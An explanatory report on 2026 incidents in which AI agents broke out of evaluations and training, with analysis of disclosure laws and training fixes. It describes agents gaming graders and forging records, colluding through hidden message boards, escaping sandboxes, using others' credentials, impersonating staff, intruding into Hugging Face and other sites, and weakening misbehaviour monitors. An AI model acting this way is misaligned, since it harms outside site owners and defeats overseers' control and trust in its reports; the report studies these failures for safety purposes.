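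A small tendency can become a large one over a long run. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance in any hour of trying something outside its task. After three hours, the chance that it has done so is about 3 per cent. After three days, it is about 52 per cent:

$$1 - 0.99^{72} \approx 0.52$$

The main model in the incident was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent, a trait the company values because difficult problems take a long time. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but with reduced safeguards.

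### Cooperation and a shared store

OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among several agents, using a dedicated tool. In rare cases during training, agents learned to improvise a way to communicate when the tool was switched off. One agent would write notes in shared storage, often just to help itself remember. Another would find them, infer that other agents were present, and reply. OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behavior.

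OpenAI gives the made-up example of an agent that writes a web address containing its answer to question 12 and a request for the answer to question 19. The address appears on a page that other agents also read. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

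The agents could communicate through Artifactory because OpenAI had given many of them the same store and password. The store was not designed to keep users apart, so an agent that was only installing software could see traces of others doing the same. A separate store for each agent would have cost more but removed that channel. The research model had trained during weeks when agents were using the store as a message board and a route to the internet, so it may have earned some of its reward by using the store in these ways.

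OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store for messages, and they advised that nobody needed to stop it. By then, agents had administrator control of the store, and their heavy use of the store took it down on 4 July.

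OpenAI set up a new store, stopped giving new agents the shared password, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents were leaving messages in folder names. OpenAI had closed the openings it knew about, but the agents still shared a store, had the same training, and were working on many of the same unsolvable tasks.

### Safeguards switched off to measure ability

A model that refuses to attack anything will score badly on ExploitGym, even if it knows how to carry out an attack. OpenAI therefore ran the evaluation without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. The agents also lacked the usual instructions to stay within bounds and the usual second model that checks risky actions before they happen.

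After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness from one of OpenAI's products. A harness is the software that gives a model instructions, tools and limits. OpenAI identifies the product as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, its coding tool, in another.

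If the result holds up, the setting has a very large effect on what a trained model does. It is less clear how much a hundredfold drop protects people when thousands of agents run at once and share what they find. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. The attack needed only one agent to find the credentials and one to find the first way into the servers. But with so few agents willing to look outside their task, the message board might never have come into regular use.

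The measurement also does not justify leaving every safeguard off during a test. A developer measuring how well a model can attack a program has to remove filters that would make the model refuse, but can keep a monitor that looks for attempts to leave the sandbox. Stopping those attempts would not lower a score earned without cheating.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

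The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning. They estimate that these covered just over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But OpenAI set the dates and the scope, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The researchers also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

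OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information and limited the researchers to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

No team could read that much text in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, read most of it and do much of the analysis. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had, and they thought its summaries tended to repeat the agents' own view of events uncritically. They checked samples by hand but still expect some errors remain.

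OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by looking online for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had discovered how to calculate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers.

The agents' instructions said that only the intended weakness would count. Agents had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that a grader would read their records to check how they had obtained the flag. They set out to make it look as if they had obtained it honestly. For example, they tried to replace the target program with an easier one and to alter the records of what they had done. They broke into Hugging Face partly to look for the grader's code or records of other agents' attempts.

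The researchers had the analysis model classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the grader for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. They also point out that an agent might have wanted the records to learn about the grader, which makes the two motives hard to separate.

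In either case, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. Which remedy would work depends on what they were looking for. A developer can keep solutions away from agents that search for them, but an agent trying to find out how its work will be graded has a reason to search any system that might contain a clue, including those of companies that have no solutions to steal.

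OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The agents attacked a company partly to get around a check they wrongly believed existed. Højmark and colleagues similarly found that o3's beliefs about the grader affected whether it kept a promise.

A desire for a high score does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt but would give the others information. One agreed to end its run early, with a great deal of time left, so that a hidden script could report on the grader. Many of these agents expected to fail anyway, because they had already seen the flag and assumed that the grader would notice. Even so, the behaviour fits OpenAI's account of training for cooperation better than plain reward hacking.

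The agents also often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote about Hugging Face's systems, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". At least one agent judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers but carried on with the intrusion. Clearer information about what was allowed would probably not have stopped most of them.

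### Was it an outlier?

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew agents away from their goal. Some of the evidence supports this. Most of the agents in the evaluation never used the message board. The research model, which only a few people at OpenAI used, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. That share depends partly on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, so it does not mean that the research model was nineteen times as likely to attack. The hundredfold drop with a product's harness also suggests that customers are much less likely to see this behaviour.

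However, these three conditions were linked, each making the next more likely. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to search its surroundings, a large budget gives it time to search, and a shared store lets it find other agents with the same problem. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance of all three occurring together.

The conditions also follow from choices that developers of advanced agents normally make. OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current leading models and that persistence is crucial for complex work. Critics who see a general fault in training can therefore cite much of OpenAI's own evidence. Rogero's survey of reward hacking, which drew on cases from several developers, also supports their view.

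Similar behaviour seems to have occurred elsewhere. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents were trying to get round internet restrictions by March 2026, and links some of this activity to OpenAI. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, believed to be from a separate group of agents. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists attempts by models from MiniMax, xAI and the developer of GLM to get past a website's restrictions during benchmark runs, though none is known to have succeeded.

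These cases are less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and outsiders mostly cannot tell what the agents had learned in training. They still suggest that the behaviour was not a fluke of one evaluation. The July attack may well have been unusual in scale, but agents that cannot finish a task seem to go beyond its limits fairly often.

### Non-existent problems and an order never to stop

An experiment in October 2026 provides some evidence on how much of this comes from an agent's instructions. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents given an impossible task would do things they had no permission to do. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the agents had to retrieve the official answers to problems that did not exist. The problems supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Punto Informatico's *Agenti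 Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that there were ten problems.

The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to give up or stop, as GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) also reports. Trajectory Labs left the model's built-in protections on. It says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently confirmed this.

On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and private evaluation records. Epoch noticed and opened a "hotline" where the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some posing as real Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up. They also made more than 200 attempts to reach the FrontierMath records. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three such events in October and reports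 that the agents accessed no private data.

The largest of these numbers partly reflect Epoch's response, since the agents could write to the hotline and query the decoy only after Epoch had set them up. The impersonation is better evidence, because the hotline let the agents ask honestly and some of them lied.

Trajectory Labs learned what had happened from the agents' records and told Epoch the next morning. The two organizations agreed to continue with a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were using a copy, found the real site's address and connected to it. Trajectory Labs blocked that address, and an agent found another. When the company blocked all direct connections, an agent read the site's public pages through an outside service. This makes it hard to argue that the agents targeted Epoch only because they believed everything was simulated.

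The agents also left each other messages in a shared cache of software packages, much as OpenAI's agents had done with Artifactory. One message described how to break into a deliberately weak copy of the site, and another agent used that method to obtain credentials and finish the task.

Epoch agreed to further tests, starting on 26 October, in which agents could reach the internet, and the agents made over 65,000 more requests to its site. Trajectory Labs also ran agents with no network and gave them a fake control that appeared to block the connection. The agents switched it off in all three complete runs. A fake control can reveal the same willingness to break a restriction without putting any outsider at risk, so the company could have started with one. It suspended its tests on 2 November.

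According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone. It admits that it should have asked Epoch first and used more safeguards.

OpenAI had trained its research model to persist, while Trajectory Labs instructed its agents to persist. If the agents ran on Gemini, models from two companies behaved similarly when given impossible tasks. This suggests that instructions can produce some of the same behavior as OpenAI's training, and that the problem is not limited to one of OpenAI's training runs.

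The instructions still do not explain the model's methods. A person whose boss tells them never to give up does not usually respond by pretending to work for another organisation. The model must have learned to do this somewhere. It could have learned it during reinforcement learning or from the text it was first trained on, and the experiment cannot show which.

Other evidence on instructions is mixed. When METR told o3 not to cheat, the model planned to cheat about as often as before. OpenAI's production instructions and harness seem to have made attacks on outside systems far rarer. The two tests used different models and measured different behaviour, and a harness changes much more than a one-sentence instruction does. The subject of an instruction may also matter. ExploitGym's rule concerned what would earn a pass, and the agents responded by trying to fake a pass. Instructions about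 which systems an agent may touch might work better, though neither test compared the two kinds of instruction.

To separate the effects of instructions and training, a researcher would have to vary both. For example, they could run versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, each with and without the order never to stop. Suppose they got the following results, which are invented here.

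| Version of the model | Attacks per 1,000 agents, ordinary instructions | Attacks per 1,000 agents, order never to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1 | 2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 10 | 300 |

The order would add one attack per thousand agents to the earlier version and 290 to the later one. We could not then attribute a fixed share of the attacks to the instructions and the rest to training, because most of them would need both. The developer controls the training, but anyone with a stubborn problem can tell an agent never to give up, and most who do will not expect it to attack somebody else's website.

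## Who else was affected in 2026 and how the incidents came to light

Staff at Hugging Face and Epoch AI noticed that agents were attacking their systems. Many of the other sites that OpenAI's agents reached in 2026 belong to volunteers, teachers or public bodies, who were less likely to notice and had fewer means of responding. The best-documented case is a small German wiki that agents turned into a message board.

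### A message board on a German wiki

DSE wiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the decade before agents began editing it. The fullest account of the incident is the report at collusion.wiki by the Nightingale collective, a group of four researchers that includes Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd. They found that agents had made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

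The agents were working on timed research tasks, each with about five questions to look up on the web. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of 43 and a half minutes, then 65 seconds for the next question. It did not know the next question during the break. An agent that found out at the start of the break would have about 41 times as long to work on it. Many agents also got questions that others had already answered, so another agent's notes could be very useful.

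OpenAI let the agents read the web but tried to stop them writing to it. The agents found a way to use their reading access to edit DSE wiki. They began on 24 May by posting lists of useful links. On 16 June they started addressing one another directly, and over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, more than one a minute.

Besides answers, the agents shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. One posted a method for getting past the sandbox's network limits, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) adds that some agents tried to work out the random seeds behind the questions to predict the next one. They also kept "heartbeat" pages, which helped them tell when their sessions were about to end.

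In June a moderator noticed the pages and began deleting them in alphabetical order. An agent spotted the order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. The Nightingale researchers report that agents also attempted to impersonate an administrator and to use cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page to run in a visitor's browser.

The people who ran the site mainly lost time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that moderators spent part of June deleting pages, but nobody has published how many hours this took. Checking 13,000 edits would take about 36 hours, even at ten seconds each. The site also handled 380,901 requests in June from the tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages, about one every seven seconds. Hardly anyone still used the wiki, so readers probably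 lost little.

### Was it training, and when did OpenAI know?

The Nightingale researchers could not tell whether the runs were training or evaluation, because they had only what the agents wrote on the wiki. Reporters have mostly called the runs tests. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was probably measuring hacking ability, but that explanation fits poorly with questions about tobacco use and construction wages.

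If the runs were training and the grader checked only the answers, reward would have strengthened the agents' use of the wiki. If the runs were an evaluation, the agents either had learned to do this in earlier training or worked it out during the runs. In both cases, sharing answers was useful because the designer chose to give many agents the same questions.

OpenAI staff almost certainly knew about the wiki in June. The site publicly logs visitors' IP addresses, and the first visits from addresses registered to OpenAI in San Francisco appeared on 21 June, in patterns that looked like a person browsing. The agents stopped editing the next day, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. This is good evidence that somebody at the company saw the pages and acted, but it does not show whether senior staff knew.

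Von Arx and Slade Byrd came across the activity in late August while searching for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They published their report on 4 September, nearly eleven weeks after the first OpenAI visits. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which draws on Reuters' reporting, OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

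The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. It did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited (The Business Times, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki*, 2026).

### What the agents cost other people

The Nightingale report prompted other volunteers to search for more sites. Within a week, they had found at least a dozen, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). The agents had mostly left messages or data on these sites without breaking in. Many of the sites were old wikis or pages for sharing text. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* also mentions the personal websites of Polish technology workers.

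By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that a notice does not necessarily mean a break-in, because OpenAI also sends one when it cannot tell whether information was meant to be public. The figure is therefore not a count of victims, and it may miss some because OpenAI was still reviewing its records and expected to notify more organisations.

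Much of the harm was the time people lost to checking and cleanup. A high-school teacher's chemistry wiki received nearly 30 edits between May and July, far fewer than DSE wiki, but the teacher still has to find and remove them. An organisation that receives a notice also has to check its own records, even if the agents took nothing.

Agents also used or exposed credentials. They searched the web for API keys and used other people's keys to get data from an FBI site for crime statistics. An API key is a passcode that lets a program use an online service. Using these keys got the agents around a limit on automated use, but the statistics were public and the agents did not reach any secret files. In another case, a model trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task posted a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository, where anyone could have copied it.

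The most prominent government case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on Medicare's statistics portal. Australian authorities learned of it only in September. TechSpot reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to that portal, and that the agents' activity on several other Australian government sites involved public information.

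Reward may have played a part in the Medicare case, but there is too little public information to say. TechSpot does not report how OpenAI graded the task or whether the agent was in training. OpenAI could also have prevented the access by limiting which sites the agent could reach.

Some sites had to handle large numbers of requests. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. The requests also left text in the university's public statistics on page visits, including the agents' queries to the FBI site and one person's access key.

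Impersonation was rarer. Agents tried it on the German wiki in June and on Epoch AI's staff in October. Even a failed attempt creates work for the staff, who then have to check whether a message from a colleague is genuine.

### Tests with a live internet connection

In other cases, a tester had connected an evaluation to the internet, either by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI (2026) describes two such cases involving its models. One happened at Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Irregular told the models to attack a simulated target and said they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the environment, so they did have access. The simulated target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real website and used credentials it found there.

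This looks like a failure of deployment only. The model appears to have mistaken the website for part of the exercise, so it was doing what the testers had asked, but to the wrong computer. Irregular reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, which also suggests that the cause was the set-up rather than one company's training.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It also turned off the filters that block dangerous requests. The institute told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. It later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models.

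In both events, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that the task did not require. In one, it reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although the set-up did not work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

The institute thinks its missing instructions may have contributed. Its deployment choices are enough to explain how the agents reached outside services, but they explain less well why a model would use someone else's token. The developer's earlier training of the model may have had some influence on that.

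Anthropic had disclosed three incidents over the summer. A fourth, from January 2026, is the closest to OpenAI's impossible tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was trying to break into a machine as part of a test when it accidentally gave the target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness.

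Claude then got out of the test environment and attacked someone else's machine. It found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and changed settings, and stopped only when it used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. A working abort command might have prevented this. But the model could also have reported that it was stuck and stopped, so training is a plausible second cause.

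Anthropic called its incidents serious but did not think they were a new kind of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend). ITPro's account does not cover how the company rewarded the model in training, so readers cannot tell from it how much the reward contributed.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table lists who first noticed the activity in five of these cases and when the public learned of it.

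| Case | When it happened | Who first noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | The company's own security team | July |
| UK AI Security Institute | Late July | The institute's monitoring | August |
| German wiki | May to July | A moderator | September |
| Medicare portal | June | Apparently OpenAI, in its review | September |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | September |

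People watching the affected systems found the problem fastest. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies made contact. The UK institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after its evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. The wiki's moderator also noticed quickly but could do little except delete pages, and the agents kept making more.

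Developers can read far more records than anyone else, including the agents' written reasoning, but they have a huge amount to search. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of records, with AI systems picking out possible cases for people to examine. It uses roughly 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Three months would cost at least $45 million, which gives OpenAI a good reason to catch such activity while it is happening.

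A search by AI can also miss relevant transcripts. Anthropic found its first three incidents by having an agent search 141,000 transcripts, but the search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found these only while assembling records to share with METR, so the outside review helped before METR had read anything.

Outside researchers depend on the records a website keeps. DSE wiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, so the Nightingale researchers could rebuild most of the deleted pages. They would have found nothing on a site that keeps no history, so the list of known sites is probably skewed towards old wikis. Outside researchers also have to infer who ran the agents. For DSE wiki, they had the agents' names, network addresses and the visits by OpenAI staff, but they will not have this much evidence for every site.

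*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters published its story. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports the same pattern for other incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages.

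Members of Congress got less information from their questions. A member's letter, unlike a subpoena, does not compel a company to answer. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about its incidents on 10 August and received a reply on 31 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. His colleague Pat Ryan said that the two of them had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases and that it had refused to answer. The wiki became public two days after Casar's second letter. In a letter sent after that, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) described a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than OpenAI had disclosed.

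Public registries mostly repeat what others have found. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* carefully summarizes the wiki case and links to the Nightingale report. The OECD monitor's AI-generated entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates the start of the activity to May 2023, three years too early. Researchers who use such entries to count incidents by year would put this one in the wrong year.

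### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it treated it as a research matter. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE. It published such findings in system cards and similar documents. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face as a security incident because it had harmed the security of both companies. In its view, the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described in its research.

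OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation or deployment. This is broadly true, and it explains why staff might not have known which procedure to follow. It is a weaker explanation for not telling the people who ran the wiki, since OpenAI did not need an industry standard to let them know that its software had filled their site with thousands of pages.

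Critics mainly objected to leaving disclosure to the company. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events and that legislators should extend them. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, said that outside reviewers like METR get access at OpenAI's discretion, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

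OpenAI promised a reporting framework on 5 September 2026 and published it eleven days later. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In that incident, a model could not find a source it needed for a test of its citations, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that. OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

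Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a possible incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to investigate and publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

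The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the slowest track is particularly for cases involving third parties, and that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face incident there. The framework therefore sets no date for many of the cases that outsiders most need to know about. There are good reasons to allow time for an investigation, especially if early publication would help other attackers, but a company could warn the affected people first and publish the full account later.

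OpenAI continued to disclose incidents after September. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that in October the company disclosed that agents had weakened an internal system meant to flag misbehaviour. OpenAI listed no affected outsiders in that case. The framework has produced more information, but OpenAI still chooses what to publish. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

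### Which laws require a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law covers companies that have started to train such a model, so it can apply to incidents that happen before the model is released.

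The law's definition of an incident may not cover what the wiki agents did. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The wiki agents' attempts to evade OpenAI's restrictions come closest to this category. A company could reasonably conclude that a message board full of research answers does not meet the threshold, and the moderator's lost time would not count. The law also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so a report to the state might not have informed the public.

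New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it covers none of these cases. Its final version closely follows California's approach. It should also apply to developers before they release a model, but it will probably exclude minor harm to outsiders for the same reason.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that accompanies the Act allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nolan mistakenly attributes the two-day and 15-day deadlines to Article 55 itself.

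The Hugging Face incident fits the category of a cybersecurity breach fairly well. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident is harder to classify, because it was not clearly a security breach or serious harm. OpenAI still reported it, and the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when. If a 15-day limit applied and OpenAI became aware of the activity on 21 June, the report was due by 6 July.

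The EU rules only partly cover training before release. Under the code, providers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development, but the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. Those duties could therefore cover a future product that misbehaves during training. It is less clear whether they cover a research model that the company never intends to release, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

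## How training was changed after the incidents, and whether that is enough

Reporting rules apply only after an agent has reached somebody else's system. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also changed how they train and test agents so that fewer would reach one.

### The pauses and what followed them

After the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let workloads resume one at a time. On 25 July it stopped all training of the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, while staff trained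 and tested at a smaller scale.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reports differ on how far OpenAI has since cut internet access. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* mentions only the company's internal evaluations, while The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* refers more broadly to its newest models.

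OpenAI paused training again after an incident on 20 September. (Some copies of the wire story, such as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, misprint the date as 2 September.) According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it looked for another way to reach the internet, found a gap in the network settings and used it to question a public chatbot. OpenAI will not resume training that model.

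Training of the other frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with no live internet access. OpenAI said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that it had already built an offline environment before the September incident and that the agent found a way out of it. The main change in October was therefore stronger containment, although much of the coverage presented offline training as the result of the incident.

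OpenAI's ban on internet access during frontier model training was still in place on 18 November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI has not explained what improvements would justify restoring access.

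### Changes to the reward

Removing impossible tasks eliminates the cases where cheating is the only behaviour that training can strengthen. To confirm that a task is possible, a developer can run a known solution in the exact environment the agent will use, check that the grader accepts it, and repeat the check whenever a tool changes. Dropping every task that no model has solved would also remove the hardest tasks that can be solved honestly. Removing impossible tasks doesn't stop all cheating, because some agents cheat even on tasks they could do honestly.

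OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent worked. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that these graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the earlier invented example, an agent attempted an impossible task 100 times and cheated successfully twice. Suppose that 30 of the 98 failures were honest reports that the task could not be done, and that the grader now gives each of those a reward of 1. The average reward rises to 0.32. Each honest report and each cheat scores about +1.46, and each false claim of success scores about −0.69. Even though nobody has caught the cheats, training now strengthens honest reports 15 times as often as cheating.

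The grader must be able to identify the broken tasks, however. If it gives 0.3 of the full reward for any report of failure, an agent does better by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 30 per cent. One solution is to break some tasks on purpose, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that when it removed the images from questions about charts, its older o3 model still answered confidently 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. That is encouraging, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the change in training may not explain the whole improvement. An agent that admits it cannot see a chart might also still break into a system to find it.

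Penalising detected cheats is risky because it can teach the agent to avoid detection. Suppose a monitor catches one of the two cheats in the original example and the developer sets its reward to zero. The other cheat is now the only success in a hundred attempts, and its score rises from +7 to about +10. If the developer instead gives the detected cheat a reward of −1, it scores −7.1 and the undetected one scores +7.1. Training then gives no net push to whatever the two attempts had in common, but whatever kept the second one hidden gets the full +7.1.

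Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar in their 2025 study of reasoning models. They penalised a model when a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about cheating but kept cheating. They advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to the reasoning, because the reasoning would then stop being useful for detecting cheating.

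Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related failure in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a model to misbehave when its prompt contained a certain trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour by finding other prompts that provoked it and penalising the result. The model then behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the prompt contained the real trigger. A model that passes tests after being penalised may therefore have learned when to misbehave, rather than to stop. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

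OpenAI plans to use more reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during training. It also relies on models' written reasoning to detect such behaviour, and that reasoning could become less reliable if the reward models score it. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion does not specify whether they do.

A stranger remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. In an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, learning to cheat on programming tasks led a model to commit sabotage in other situations. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This approach might limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. It seems a poor fit for tasks where cheating means breaking into someone else's computer, because the developer would be telling the model that this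 is acceptable too.

### Changes to where agents explore

An agent in OpenAI's offline environment still has a browser, code tools and applications, but the web pages are stored copies, and it may contact other agents only with permission. If it does something reckless on a website, it affects OpenAI's copy, so the real site's owner has no damage to repair.

The environment still has some outside connections, which OpenAI kept for logging, measurement and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI staff then set teams of agents to attack the research systems, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that had kept a connection. OpenAI says it has fixed these weaknesses. It also says the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit without its monitors noticing.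 This does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have caught.

Physically separating the data centres from the internet would go further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said this would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and doubted the extra security would justify the cost.

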